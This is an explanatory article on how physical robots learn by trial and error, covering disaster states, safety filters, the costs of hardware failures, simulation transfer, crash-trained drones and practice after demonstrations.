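# Training physical robots: learning from failure or avoiding disaster states

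## How robots learn by trial and error, and what counts as a disaster

Robot learning is the study of how robots can acquire skills from data or from their own attempts, instead of following movements an engineer programmed. One of its main methods is reinforcement learning, in which the robot tries actions, receives a numerical score, and shifts toward the actions that score well. The method depends on mistakes, because a robot that has never made one has no data on what a mistake looks like or how to recover from it. Mistakes are harmless in simulation, where software stands in for the robot and its surroundings, but on a physical machine a few of them injure someone, destroy the hardware, or do other irreversible harm.

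Researchers have taken two broad approaches to this problem. They can let the robot fail while trying to limit the damage and make the failures informative, or try to have the robot recognise the worst outcomes in advance and avoid them. A single robot may use both approaches, but they require different data and go wrong in different ways.

### The learning loop

A robot arm learning to push a plug into a socket illustrates all the parts of trial-and-error learning. The task is harder than it looks. Schoettler, Nair and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Industrial Insertion Tasks with Visual Inputs*, found that a positioning error of one millimetre could make insertion fail consistently, and the arm must also press hard enough to overcome friction at the socket. Because this kind of contact is difficult to capture in equations, the group used trial and error.

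In *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a Franka arm, a common research robot, on a recent version of the task. The gripper starts about 15 cm from the socket, holding the plug. At every step the robot reads as much of its *state* as its sensors reveal, through images from two wrist cameras and measurements of the gripper's position, its speed and the forces acting on it. It then takes an *action*, a small shift or rotation of the gripper. The *policy* is the rule that turns the sensor readings into the next action. Here it is a neural network, which training adjusts. The *reward* is the score, which a person set in this experiment by marking each outcome as a success or not. An attempt ended when the plug was in or after 300 steps.

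A reward that only records success or failure gives a plug that is almost in the same score as one that never came near the socket. This kind of reward is popular because it is easy to get right. Schoettler and colleagues gave a reward of 1 when the USB connection went live and 0 otherwise. In *Event2Reward* (2026), a human operator judges whether the plug is fully seated, and the robot has at most 190 steps. More detailed rewards can teach the wrong behavior. When Schoettler's group rewarded the arm for how closely the camera image matched an image of the finished job, the policy sometimes learned to move down in front of the socket or behind it, which earned reward without inserting the plug.

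At first the policy is bad, and the robot finds out what works by *exploration*, which means trying actions whose results are not yet known. Exploring by luck alone is slow. Liu and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one that began from 20 human demonstrations and then explored unaided. After eight minutes of training, the earlier method succeeded in 0 of 50 test insertions. Their own method used automatic corrections, based on a single demonstration, to nudge the arm back on course whenever it strayed. With the corrections switched off, the arm succeeded in 50 of 50. The plug and socket stayed in the same places throughout the comparison, so it measures speed of learning more than general skill. The learned policy was also faster than the demonstration, taking 54 steps instead of 99.

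### Learning from the difference between predictions

The reward arrives only at the end, after dozens of moves, so the robot has to work out which moves led to success or failure. Both plug experiments do this with a *value function*, which estimates how much reward the robot can still expect from its current state. A *Q-value* is a version of this estimate for a particular action in a particular state.

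Later rewards count for less, which pushes the robot towards shorter routes. Liu and colleagues multiplied each reward by 0.97 for every step of delay, so at the start of an attempt, a reward of 1 is worth about 0.20 if it comes on the 54th step and about 0.05 if it comes on the 99th.

Nobody tells the robot the correct values. It learns them by comparing one prediction with the next. Suppose the gripper holds the plug just above the socket and the value function predicts 0.60. One move later the plug has tilted against the rim, no reward has come, and the prediction is down to 0.40. The first estimate was evidently too optimistic, and the size of the error is

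reward received + 0.97 × new prediction − old prediction = 0 + 0.388 − 0.60 = −0.212.

Training lowers the old estimate by a fraction of that amount. Next time, the estimate for the move that led there will drop a little too, and over many attempts the correction spreads back from the jam to the moves that caused it. The robot can learn from an attempt before it ends.

The estimates can also stay wrong for long periods. Liu and colleagues list inaccurate Q-values among the common reasons human supervisors had to step in during earlier work. In these cases, the policy keeps steering the robot away from the socket because its Q-values for those moves are too high.

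### When a failure becomes a disaster

A *failure* is any attempt that does not achieve the task. A *disaster state* is one the robot must never reach, because the harm is severe or permanent. A plug that misses the socket is a useful failure. An arm that crushes a technician's hand against the workbench, or breaks its own wrist by pressing on a jammed plug, has reached a disaster state. The broken wrist is plausible, since *From Reach to Insert* (2026), a paper on precision assembly, points out that tight clearances can produce large forces and safety risks.

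Most failures are harmless. In *Visual Sim-to-Real Learning for Robotic Insertion under Geometric Variations* (2026), a robot places steel reinforcing bars into a slotted rack using a policy learned in simulation. In about 20% of the real insertions, the bar struck the rack first, and the policy backed it out and tried again until it went in. No one had programmed the retry, and the reward contained no term for it. In some other runs, the policy kept twisting the jammed bar until it had rolled too far in the grip for the robot to recover. Those attempts failed but did no serious harm.

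*Failure-Aware RL* (Li, Lei and colleagues, 2026) studies "Intervention-requiring Failures", after which a person has to come and put things right. Its examples include broken glass, objects knocked out of reach and a damaged arm. This is a sensible category for anyone running a laboratory, but it is wider than disaster, since a person can easily retrieve an object the robot can't reach. To count these failures, the paper uses a signal that is 1 when the robot breaks a stated limit and 0 when it does not. Breaking such a limit is called a *violation*. Experiments count violations instead of disasters because collecting enough disasters for useful statistics would mean allowing serious harm, such as crushed hands, to happen many times.

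Whether a mistake counts as a disaster depends partly on what the robot is handling. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a factory cell where a cable that sticks during insertion trips a force sensor, and the robot pulls the cable back and tries again. The same cell has a soldering iron with a tip so easily damaged that a clumsy approach a cable would survive can ruin it. The team found safe exploration with the iron particularly difficult.

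Whether a fall is a disaster depends on the robot and its surroundings. According to *SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a single uncontrolled fall can destroy the expensive sensors of a 30 to 80 kg humanoid and damage its motors beyond repair. For *Berkeley Humanoid* (2024), Liao, Zhang and colleagues deliberately built a smaller robot, weighing 16 kg and about the size of a five-year-old. They note that falls of small, light robots typically damage neither the machine nor its surroundings, but that large robots with powerful motors can severely injure people nearby, so a fall is more dangerous in a crowded room than in an empty one. To limit the damage from falls, Meng and colleagues trained a second policy that takes over once a fall is unavoidable and shields the fragile parts. On a full-scale humanoid, it cut peak contact forces by 68.3% compared with unprotected falls.

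Someone therefore has to define what counts as a disaster for this robot in this place, and the reward may not reflect that definition. *Cautious Adaptation For Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Settings* (2020) gives the example of a car. Driving into a wall ends the trip, so it already earns a low reward. Driving onto the curb to cut a corner may be just as unacceptable to the designer, yet it can earn a high reward. To learn to avoid the curb, the car needs separate labels that mark which states are unsafe.

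### Two uses of negative feedback

*Negative feedback* is any signal that marks an action or a state as bad, such as a penalty, a violation label, or a person hitting the stop button. Training can use this feedback to score an action after its consequences have occurred, or to build a predictor of which actions lead to disaster so that the robot can avoid them.

The first argument for scoring after the fact is that a robot can learn much of what it needs to know about contact only by making contact. Schoettler and colleagues tested a hand-written controller on the USB plug. When the socket was exactly where the controller expected it, the plug went in every time. When the target location was off by a millimetre, the success rate fell to 60%. A version that had learned corrections through trial and error, using only the live-connection signal, succeeded 84% of the time with the same error,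 though with 25 runs per condition the gap is only indicative. With an accurate target location, the learned version succeeded in 88% of runs, slightly worse than the hand-written controller.

Imitating people is the natural alternative to trial and error, but it tends to give a robot little experience of failure. *From Reach to Insert* describes how, in pure imitation, small errors add up during contact until the robot is *out of distribution*, in situations unlike its training data, where its predictions may be unreliable. The same concern applies to *vision-language-action models*, the large networks that turn camera images and a verbal instruction into robot actions. When Liu and colleagues trained a robot by imitation from 20 demonstrations, it inserted the plug in 2 of 50 tests. Shielding a learner from its own errors can also hurt performance. When the same team left the automatic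 corrections on throughout training for a drawer-opening task, performance peaked and then declined, partly, they thought, because the robot relied too much on the help. On this view, protecting a robot from every failure makes it fragile, and most failures do too little harm to justify the protection.

But a penalty for breaking the wrist arrives only after the wrist is broken. Value estimates also weigh bad outcomes against good ones, which may be the wrong way to treat a disaster. Ameloot (2016), in *On Avoidance Learning with Partial Observability*, gives a small example with two actions. One always earns a reward of +1, while the other alternates indefinitely between 800 turns of +5 and 800 turns of −10. The second action is worse on average, but a learner that keeps updating on recent experience will rate it highly during each good spell, and its estimate never settles. Ameloot's alternative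 replaces numerical rewards with true-or-false feedback, and the algorithm permanently flags an action the first time it produces a bad outcome. It also flags actions that lead into *doomed states*, where disaster has not yet happened but no available action can prevent it. The drawback is that an action that went wrong once through bad luck stays forbidden. The argument is theoretical, with grid worlds as illustrations.

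Predicting catastrophes can restrict a robot less than a permanent ban. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) trains a second network, called a fear model, on states that came shortly before a catastrophe and states that did not. The network estimates the probability that a catastrophe is only a few moves away, and the training procedure scales that probability and subtracts it from the value estimate. States near a catastrophe therefore get lower values, which discourages the robot from entering them. The tests used toy problems and Atari games, where a lost life counted as a catastrophe, so they involved no physical harm.

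Li and colleagues tested a safety system on a physical robot arm. Its *world model* predicts what the robot will sense after a given action, and its *safety critic* uses those predictions to estimate how likely the action is to lead to a violation soon. If the estimate is too high, a *recovery policy* takes over and brings the arm back to a safer state. Engineers use the term *safety filter* for any component that checks proposed actions and replaces the unsafe ones. Across three real tasks, the system cut failures requiring intervention by 73.1% on average and raised task performance by 11.3%, which suggests that caution need not slow learning.

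But the predictor needs either examples of disasters or knowledge that the designer puts in by hand. The fear model learns from catastrophes that its own learner has already reached, and Ameloot's algorithm has to encounter a bad outcome before it can flag anything. Li and colleagues recorded demonstrations of failure and recovery beforehand.

### An old trade-off

That last option is more than thirty years old. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning in Motion Planning*, presented at the 1993 NeurIPS machine learning conference, Singh, Barto and colleagues warned that exploration could have catastrophic results, which researchers often modelled as "failure" states. They also said that earlier work on reinforcement learning had not addressed how to guarantee a minimum level of performance during learning.

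Their simulated robot had to cross two rooms joined by a corridor, as fast as possible and without touching the walls. In place of raw accelerations they gave it two ready-made steering rules, both derived from a map of the obstacles. One rule pushes the robot straight away from walls and the other has it skirt along them. All that the robot learned was how to blend the two at each point, with a mixing number *k* between 0 and 1:

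action = (1 − *k*) × keep-away rule + *k* × skirt-along rule.

Under certain conditions, every such blend takes an idealised robot with no limits on its acceleration to the goal without a collision, so exploration within the blends is safe. The guarantee does not strictly hold for a robot with limited acceleration, though the risk is still lower.

Singh and colleagues then ran an ordinary learner in the two-room environment, free to choose any acceleration. It needed more than 20,000 trials to reach the level that the blending robot had reached in 100, and it hit the walls more than 200 times on the way. Its final solution was 6% better than the blending robot's. They considered the lost performance an appropriate trade in many problems. The crashes in their experiment cost nothing, but with a real robot, whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the cost of each crash.

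## Counting what failures cost on real hardware

Trial and error suits a physical robot only if the robot can survive all the errors it makes while learning and its owner can pay for them. Doubling the number of trials roughly doubles the cost of ordinary failures. But over many trials, the chance of at least one disaster can approach certainty, even if each trial looks safe.

### How a small risk adds up

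Suppose a robot has a 0.1% chance of reaching a disaster state in any one trial. It gets through one trial safely with probability 0.999. If *p* is the chance of disaster per trial and *N* the number of trials, then

chance of at least one disaster = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ = 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.993.

Over 5,000 trials, the robot has a 99.3% chance of at least one disaster, and the chance passes 50% after 693 trials. Five thousand trials is not excessive, since the unrestricted learner in Singh and colleagues' two-room experiment needed more than 20,000.

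The same formula gives the risk per trial that a project can tolerate. To keep the total chance below 1% over 5,000 trials, *p* must be no more than 1 − 0.99¹ᐟ⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 in a million, which is about 500 times lower than for the robot above. A 1% chance may be acceptable for a broken wrist joint but far too high for a crushed hand, so each project has to choose its own limit.

The calculation assumes that all trials are independent and equally dangerous, but a robot is usually more dangerous early in training. When the risk changes over time, the total chance of a disaster depends roughly on the sum of the chances for each trial, as long as each is small. Early trials can therefore use up the whole allowance. If the robot above became perfectly safe after its first 500 trials, it would have had a 39% chance of a disaster by then.

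Cutting the number of trials on the real machine helps as much as making each one safer. With 50 hardware trials instead of 5,000, the robot can run a risk of about 2 in 10,000 per trial and keep the total risk within the same 1%.

### Time, wear and human attention

Even a harmless failed trial takes time and adds wear to the robot. Telrandhe and Sharma (2026) measured both in *Practice Is Not Free*. They built a small six-motor arm that places a cube in a tray, then takes it out again. Each task undoes the other, so a success sets up the next attempt without anyone having to reset the scene. For every attempt, their software logged the time, the total distance the joints moved (a rough measure of wear) and the number of times a person had to help.

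In a ten-minute pilot, the arm succeeded in 6 of 11 attempts. The five failures took up 56% of the time it spent running its policies. A success took 18 to 40 seconds, while a failure typically ran to the time limit of about 48 seconds. At that rate, 5,000 failed attempts would take 67 hours. The arm also needed about five seconds after each attempt to return to its starting pose. Without that step, the placing policy failed in all five attempts, because each one began wherever the last had ended.

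Over a further 51 minutes, failures took 27% of the execution time under one scheduling rule. Under a second rule, which called for help after two failures in a row, they took 36%, though the difference was not statistically significant. The second rule also required more human time, and most of the extra was spent on cubes that the arm had knocked out of reach. The policies did not change during these sessions, and a robot still learning from scratch would probably fail more often.

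Telrandhe and Sharma propose giving every attempt a net value:

net value = skill gained − (*a* × seconds + *b* × joint travel + *c* × human interventions).

The operator chooses *a*, *b* and *c*, and so has to decide how much robot time an interruption is worth. The pair have tried a version of this rule on their logs but have not yet run it on the arm. The rule accounts for routine losses well enough, but a disaster needs the separate calculation above.

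Some failures stop the learning without breaking anything. Late in the pilot, the arm twice hovered a centimetre or two above the cube and failed to grasp it. It would have repeated the same attempt indefinitely because its scheduler had no other option. The review *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) argues that a robot can keep improving on its own only while it stays in states where it can still learn from acting. If the cube falls on the floor or the wrist breaks, learning stops until someone picks up the cube or repairs the arm.

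### What broke and what survived

In *The Open Ant*, Lupu, Spieler and colleagues (2026) built a 1.2 kg four-legged robot to withstand learning on real hardware. They ran a simple learning algorithm on it five times, for 80 minutes each. In every run, the robot reached a slow but competent walk of 2 to 4 cm per second within about an hour. It also learned to walk in every run with a more elaborate algorithm.

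The robot wore holes in its feet, and the team fitted rubbery 3D-printed socks to protect them. A leg broke during one of the learning runs, but the team repaired it within ten minutes and carried on. Earlier in development, hip covers, leg housings and the outer shell had cracked. The legs also caught in the power and data cables, and each time a person had to pause the run and untangle them. The feet ground fine dust off the wooden floor. That is minor compared with the broken glass among Li and colleagues' examples, but any robot that learns by contact may damage what it touches.

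The parts cost about USD 2,200. A USD 500 version uses weaker motors, which repeatedly gave overheating warnings. In a stress test with the joints held still under load, one knee motor shut down after about 30 minutes. Cheaper parts cost less to replace but may need replacing more often.

These results support learning on hardware, but Lupu and colleagues had designed the robot to avoid many of the dangers. They chose oversized motors and a leg layout that prevents the robot from hitting itself. If the robot rolls over, it can walk on its back, provided its knees have their full range of movement. It walks back and forth, so nobody has to carry it back to the start. The team also considered a humanoid walking task and noted that it would have needed burdensome manual resets.

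The team also used simulation to find good settings for the simple algorithm, testing 100 configurations ten times each. At 80 minutes per run, those 1,000 runs would have taken about eight weeks on the physical robot.

The Berkeley Humanoid, a light two-legged robot from 2024, withstood falls well. Liao and colleagues recorded 38 falls on grass, unpaved roads, stone brick and a running track, and found only two faults, caused by loose screws and glue. After most falls, they had the robot running again within three to five seconds.

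However, this robot had learned to walk in simulation, and its recorded falls happened during testing and debugging. They show that it can survive occasional falls, but not that it could learn to walk by falling. At a rate of two faults in 38 falls, 1,000 falls would require about 53 repairs, although fixing the first few weak points might lower the rate.

The robot cost about USD 10,000 without arms, while Liao and colleagues list full-size machines at USD 90,000 and USD 250,000. Traditional full-size humanoids need two or three people and a gantry to handle them, and their motors can produce around 300 newton-metres of torque, which makes them dangerous to bystanders. Reinforcing a robot doesn't protect the person it hits, and the added weight can make the impact worse.

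### Making each failure cheaper

One option is to build a robot that tolerates damage. *Real-Time Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Tasks with a Parallel Soft Robot* (2025) describes a soft robot that learned to balance entirely on hardware, in one continuous episode. Halfway through some runs, the researchers buckled half of its actuators or broke them with a bolt cutter, and the robot still learned almost as well as it did without damage. If a robot is cheap enough, researchers can even make it fail on purpose, as one group did when it trained a drone on its own crashes.

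Rigid humanoids tolerate falls less well. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that their metal bodies neither absorb impacts well nor heal. Its policy learned to brace the robot's upper arms in a triangle, which distributes the impact over several parts, and to spread the legs to lower the centre of mass.

In *Robot Crash Course*, a Disney Research project, Strauch, Müller and colleagues (2025) trained a robot to fall softly into a pose chosen by an artist. In earlier experiments, their 16.2 kg biped had suffered most damage to its head, followed by its shoulders and elbows. They therefore weighted the penalty for impact force by body part, with 4 for the head, 3 for the shoulders, 2 for the elbows and 1 for the pelvis and legs. The penalty grew with the square of the force, so one hard blow incurred a larger penalty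 than several gentle ones.

After training in simulation, the team pushed the real robot over with a stick while varying the push and the target pose. The same robot completed all the tests with no noticeable damage. This is encouraging, but the team tested only one robot and did not compare the damage with that from unprotected falls on hardware. The policy also cannot detect an oncoming fall.

Meng and colleagues added that missing part. In simulation, their fall predictor gave about 0.4 seconds of warning and wrongly flagged 0.06% of stable states. Also in simulation, their policy cut peak contact force by 68.3% compared with a robot that kept trying to walk. On real hardware they measured impulse, which is force multiplied by time, and the peak was 22.1% lower than for a robot whose joints went slack but damped. The system works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground, although stairs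 and ledges often cause the worst damage.

Automatic resets save human time. In reset-free learning, one policy attempts the task and another returns the robot to a state from which it can try again. *ReBound* (2026), which applies the idea to fast driving, lists earlier uses on legged robots, cable insertion, robot hands and mobile manipulators. To account for recovery time after a collision, its learner uses the value of the state it will reach after recovering, discounted by the length of the recovery. With the discount of 0.97 per step from the plug task, a 50-step recovery would leave only 22% of the value. If the learner ignores the delay, it underestimates how bad collisions are, and learning becomes unstable.

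The survey *Physical AI* (2026) reports that SERL, a system that combines automatic rewards with reset policies, learned assembly, cable routing and object relocation on real robots in 25 to 50 minutes. It also reports that another system, DayDreamer, taught a four-legged robot to stand up and walk in an hour without resets. The survey still concludes that safe exploration needs human oversight and physical safeguards.

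### Moving the failures into simulation

Failures do the least damage in simulation. Strauch and colleagues ran 4,096 simulated copies of their robot at once on a single graphics card for about 48 hours. At 50 decisions per second, the training run comes to about 4.7 years of simulated experience. Collecting this experience on hardware would have made little sense, because the robot would have gone through thousands of the falls that the policy was meant to soften.

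In simulation, a trainer can also let a robot continue after a mistake. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Really Need Immediate Resets?*, studied robots learning to drive between obstacles. Trainers usually restart the scene after every collision. When the team restarted only after the second collision, the simulated robot's success rate on an unfamiliar map rose from 74% to 80%, with any collision in testing still counted as a failure. Continuing after the first collision had given the robot practice in difficult spots that a restart would have taken it away from.

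To transfer a policy from simulation to a real robot, researchers often vary the simulator's physics during training, a technique called *domain randomisation*. No simulated robot matches the real one exactly, but a policy that copes with thousands of slightly different simulated robots is more likely to cope with the real one.

*Natural Humanoid Walk Using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how the company Figure trained a walking controller for its humanoid robot, Figure 02. Figure trained a single policy on thousands of virtual robots with different physical properties, which walked over varied terrain and dealt with trips, slips and shoves. This produced years of data in a few hours. The company then ran the policy on ten real robots with no further tuning. A fast feedback loop corrected the motor torque around a thousand times per second to make up for errors in the simulated motors.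 This is the company's own account, and it gives no fall rates. The company acknowledges that training in simulation guarantees success only on the simulated robots.

Too much variation in training can make a policy overly cautious, because it has to work under every condition. Liao and colleagues measured their robot's parts so that they could vary the simulated hardware only slightly, for example by 10% either way for the mass of each limb segment. They varied the ground much more, with friction coefficients from 0.2 to 1.25. Over a 60-second test, the robot's average error in following a commanded forward speed was 0.051 metres per second in simulation and 0.058 on hardware. The sideways error was 0.086 in simulation and 0.116 on hardware. The match was close, but the test covered only ordinary walking, which is easier to simulate than a crash.

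### Where simulators go wrong

A robot trained in simulation can learn to earn reward by exploiting the simulator's errors. In early experiments with the Open Ant, some policies earned high rewards by jittering the feet very fast. The simulated robot slid forward, but the real one could not move that way. Lupu and colleagues changed the softness and damping of the simulated contacts, then sent rapid commands to the motors to check that the sliding had stopped.

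Even a useful simulator can rank policies wrongly. The same team trained 2,304 policies in simulation and tried ten of them on the robot. All ten walked in the right direction, but the best policy in simulation came sixth on hardware. The test concerned walking speed, but a simulator could make a similar error about safety, so the policy with the fewest simulated disasters may not be the safest on the real machine.

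Simulators are particularly weak at modelling contact, which is when most of the damage occurs. Strauch and colleagues had to cap simulated forces at 10,000 newtons during training because the physics software sometimes produced absurdly large ones. Meng and colleagues found that small overlaps between neighbouring parts of the simulated body created enormous, unrealistic forces, so they left those contacts out of the penalty. Both fixes are sensible, but they make the training signal for a hard impact depend partly on the designer's corrections.

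Wear creates a different problem because it changes the real robot after the simulation has finished. The holes in the Open Ant's feet altered their structure, and the dust changed their grip on the floor. Lupu and colleagues see such changes as a reason to keep learning on the real robot, where the physics is correct by definition. That argument is strongest when the changes are gradual and failures do little damage. If the robot could fall onto a bystander while adapting to a worn part, it is safer to stop and replace the part.

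### Choosing a training route

A team can first estimate how many hardware trials it needs and multiply that by the time, wear and human help per trial. It can then identify the worst plausible outcome, estimate its chance per trial, and calculate the chance that it happens at least once over all the trials. If either result is unacceptable, the team has to reduce the damage and recovery work from each failure, make failures rarer, or move them into simulation.

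The choice of algorithm also affects how many new attempts a robot must make. *On-policy* methods learn from attempts by the current policy and need new ones as it changes, while *off-policy* methods can reuse old attempts. *Physical AI* recommends on-policy learning where simulation is cheap and says off-policy learning is often preferable where robot time is expensive. This is not a strict rule, since the simple algorithm that learned to walk on the Open Ant's hardware was on-policy.

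The table gives a starting point for each combination. A simulator counts as good here if it reproduces the failures that matter, including the contacts that cause them. The boundaries are a matter of judgement, and a team unsure whether an outcome is reversible should assume it is not.

| Cost of one failure | Reversible? | Simulator | Training route to favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds of robot time, such as a missed plug | Yes, by the robot itself | Good or poor | Trial and error on hardware, with automatic resets |
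| Minutes of human time or a cheap part, such as a tangled cable or a snapped plastic leg | Yes, with help | Good | Learn in simulation, then finish with a short run on hardware |
| Minutes of human time or a cheap part | Yes, with help | Poor | Learn on sturdy hardware with an off-policy method, to keep the number of trials low |
| An expensive repair, such as after a full-size humanoid falls | Only slowly | Good | Learn in randomised simulation, and use hardware for supervised tests with fall protection |
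| An expensive repair | Only slowly | Poor | Start from demonstrations and explore within narrow limits, or learn on a cheaper stand-in |
| Serious injury or loss of the robot | No | Good | Confine the disasters to simulation; on hardware, keep people out of reach and use a safety filter |
| Serious injury or loss of the robot | No | Poor | Rule out free exploration; change the setup until the disaster is physically impossible, or use a controller that engineers can verify |

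## Learning from the failures a robot can afford

When a failure wastes only a few seconds or breaks a cheap part, the robot can use it as training data. These failures provide examples of the robot's own mistakes, which demonstrations rarely include.

### A drone that learned from its own crashes

In *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017) wanted a cheap drone to fly indoors using only its forward camera. They argued that recordings of human pilots would not be enough, because people never fly into obstacles they can avoid. They also doubted that a policy trained in a simulator would work in cluttered rooms. They therefore collected data by crashing a real drone about 11,500 times.

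The drone was a hobby model, the Parrot AR-Drone 2.0, with a protective hull that let it hit things without damaging its rotors. It took off, flew straight in a random direction until it hit something, then returned to its starting point and picked another direction. The team repeated this in 20 indoor environments over about 40 hours of flying, an average of one crash every 12 or 13 seconds. After training a first policy on these crashes, they let it fly the drone and recorded the collisions it still caused, which gave them harder examples.

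The images were labelled automatically. When the drone's accelerometer registered an impact, the software cut the recording. It then labelled the images from the start of the flight as safe to continue and the last ones before the impact as unsafe, and ignored those in between. A neural network learned from these labels to estimate, for any image, the probability that the drone could keep flying straight.

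That estimate says nothing about where to turn, so the team ran the network three times on each camera image: on the left part, on the whole image and on the right part. If the output for the whole image was above a threshold, the drone flew forward and steered according to

turning rate ∝ output for right part − output for left part.

If it was below the threshold, the drone stopped and turned towards the side with the higher output until the way ahead looked clear.

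Gandhi and colleagues tested the drone in six places, two of which it had seen in training, with five flights in each. They compared it with flying straight in the best available direction, and with a steering rule that used another network's depth estimates. They also had people fly the drone by joystick while they saw only the camera image. The table gives the average distance in metres flown before a collision. A flight also ended if the drone began circling on the spot.

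| Test environment | Straight line | Depth estimates | Trained on crashes | Human pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor with a glass door | 3.3 | 3.1 | 27.9 | 84.0 |
| Office floor (seen in training) | 6.2 | 14.0 | 54.0 | 99.9 |
| Building entrance (seen in training) | 2.7 | 13.4 | 42.3 | 119.6 |
| Short corridors with right-angle turns | 4.2 | 11.6 | 22.4 | 70.6 |
| Narrow corridor | 6.2 | 24.9 | 115.2 | 95.7 |
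| Narrow corridor with chairs | 2.7 | 25.5 | 86.9 | 69.3 |

The drone trained on crashes flew about two to nine times as far as the one using depth estimates. Its relative advantage was largest at the glass door, where the depth network tended to overestimate the distance to the nearest obstacle. The crash data included collisions with glass, and the team suggest that the network trained on it had learned to recognize glass from visual features. The crash-trained drone also beat the human pilots in both versions of the narrow corridor, but the pilots did much better everywhere else.

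The drone learned from failure successfully, but it had no reward or value function. It learned to predict collisions, with thousands of cheap crashes supplying the negative feedback, and a simple rule used those predictions to steer. One of the clearest examples of learning from failure is therefore also an example of avoidance. The drone could still crash, and its flights in the glass-door corridor lasted an average of 57 seconds.

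Later work suggests that the crashes were useful but not essential. According to the survey *Deep Learning and Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020), a drone network trained on measured distances to obstacles flew 1.7 times as long without a collision as one trained on crashes, and 4.6 times as long as one trained to copy an expert pilot. Training on crashes apparently worked better than imitation, but training on distances worked better still, and a drone can measure those without crashing.

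### Practice after demonstrations

The drone began with random flights, but a robot that makes coffee can't usefully begin with random movements, because they would almost never produce a cup of coffee. It needs demonstrations first and can learn from its failures afterwards. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes RECAP, a method of this kind that the robotics company Physical Intelligence developed for a vision-language-action model.

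Training starts with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots, followed by demonstrations of the target task. The robot then attempts the task by itself, and a person labels each attempt as a success or a failure. In some attempts, an operator takes over by remote control when the robot makes a mistake, which produces an example of how to recover.

The hard part is deciding what to do with the failed attempts. A robot that copied them would learn to repeat its mistakes. The mistake may also come long before the failure. Physical Intelligence's *π*0.6* (2025), a web page that accompanies the paper, gives the example of a portafilter, the handled metal basket that holds the coffee in an espresso machine. If the robot picks up the portafilter at the wrong angle, it later struggles to insert it into the machine. The training has to mark the grasp as the mistake,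 although the difficulty appears only during insertion.

RECAP does this with a value function. Each step of an attempt earns a reward of −1, except the last, which earns 0 after a success and a large negative number after a failure. On a successful attempt, the total reward still to come is therefore minus the number of steps left. The value function learns to predict this total from the camera images and the instruction, so its prediction rises when the robot makes progress and falls when something goes wrong. It learns from how each recorded attempt turned out, whereas the value functions in the plug experiments learned by comparing one prediction with the next. Amin and colleagues say a more elaborate estimator could do better, but they found this one simple and highly reliable.

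The next quantity is the *advantage*, which measures whether a stretch of actions went better or worse than expected:

advantage = rewards over the stretch + value afterwards − value before.

Suppose the value is −300 as the gripper closes on the portafilter, meaning success should take another 300 steps. Fifty steps later the grip is good and the value is −230. The advantage is −50 − 230 + 300 = +20, so the robot is 20 steps ahead of expectations. With a bad grip the value might be −290 instead, and the advantage would be −50 − 290 + 300 = −40.

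The software reduces this number to a label, which is positive if the advantage exceeds a threshold for the task and negative otherwise. The policy receives the label as extra text alongside the instruction and camera images, and learns which actions go with which label. After training, the robot always receives the positive label, so it produces the kind of action that went better than expected. Bad actions can stay in the training data because the policy learns to associate them with the negative label. Human corrections always get the positive label, on the assumption that the operator knows what to do.

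The team then repeats the cycle with the improved policy. Each round, they train a new policy on all the data collected for the task, starting again from the original pretrained model, which helps stop errors from building up.

### What the robot gained from practice

Amin and colleagues tested RECAP with a pair of robot arms on a fixed base, on tasks that included folding laundry, making espresso and assembling cardboard boxes. The results come from the developer itself, and human raters decided which attempts succeeded.

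The gains were largest on the harder tasks. For espresso and for a mixed laundry task, scored on button-up shirts, practice more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate, compared with the same model after demonstrations alone. Final success rates were above 90% on every task except the mixed laundry. An espresso attempt had to finish within 200 seconds, and it failed if the robot dropped the portafilter or spilled the coffee. The team also ran the espresso robot for 13 hours straight, which shows endurance but does not provide a measured failure rate.

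Two of the experiments show how much a robot can learn without human corrections. In the first, the robot autonomously folded T-shirts and shorts in two rounds of 300 attempts each. The robot's successes per hour rose by 50%. Its success rate passed 90% in the first round, and in the second it mainly became faster.

The second targeted a single recurring error. The team laid out a T-shirt in a way that often led the earlier policy to fold it wrongly, and counted a fold as successful only if the collar was centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 autonomous attempts, with no corrections or new demonstrations, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. This is the clearest evidence in the paper that a robot can learn to avoid a specific failure by repeating the task and finding out which attempts went wrong.

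Box assembly also used corrections. Each round had 600 autonomous attempts and 360 with an operator ready to step in. Successes per hour fell after the first round, then reached double the starting rate after the second. Most remaining failures came from running out of time. The main experiments never ran the same task both with and without corrections, so they don't measure how much the corrections added. The team thinks corrections fix large mistakes and show the robot solutions it would not find alone, but help less with speed and fine detail, partly because taking over disrupts the attempt and even experts do it inconsistently.

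How the training uses the failures also matters. The team gave the same T-shirt data to two established methods, and both struggled to improve on the starting policy. One of them gives little weight to actions that turned out badly, so it discards much of the information in the failures. The methods differ in other ways too, but the result fits the case for keeping bad attempts in the data.

A robot that already has the basics can also practise just the hardest few seconds of a job. In Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026), the large model stays fixed while a much smaller policy learns to adjust its actions during the delicate part of a task. The tasks included plugging in a power cord, plugging in an Ethernet cable and driving a tiny screw. Training for the Ethernet cable took two hours, of which 15 minutes was robot data and the rest was resets and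 other overhead. The median insertion took 66 time steps, compared with 228 for the original model and 146 for a person operating the robot remotely. Half of the final policy's attempts were faster than any human demonstration in the data set. These are again the company's figures, but imitation alone would be unlikely to produce such a result, since copying demonstrators doesn't train a robot to be faster than all of them.

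### Turning failures into recovery skills

Some failures leave the robot in a situation it has never learned to handle. A robot stacking rings on a peg may release one at an angle, so that it catches on the tip. The robot then needs to push the ring down, but demonstrations of good stacking don't show a ring getting stuck.

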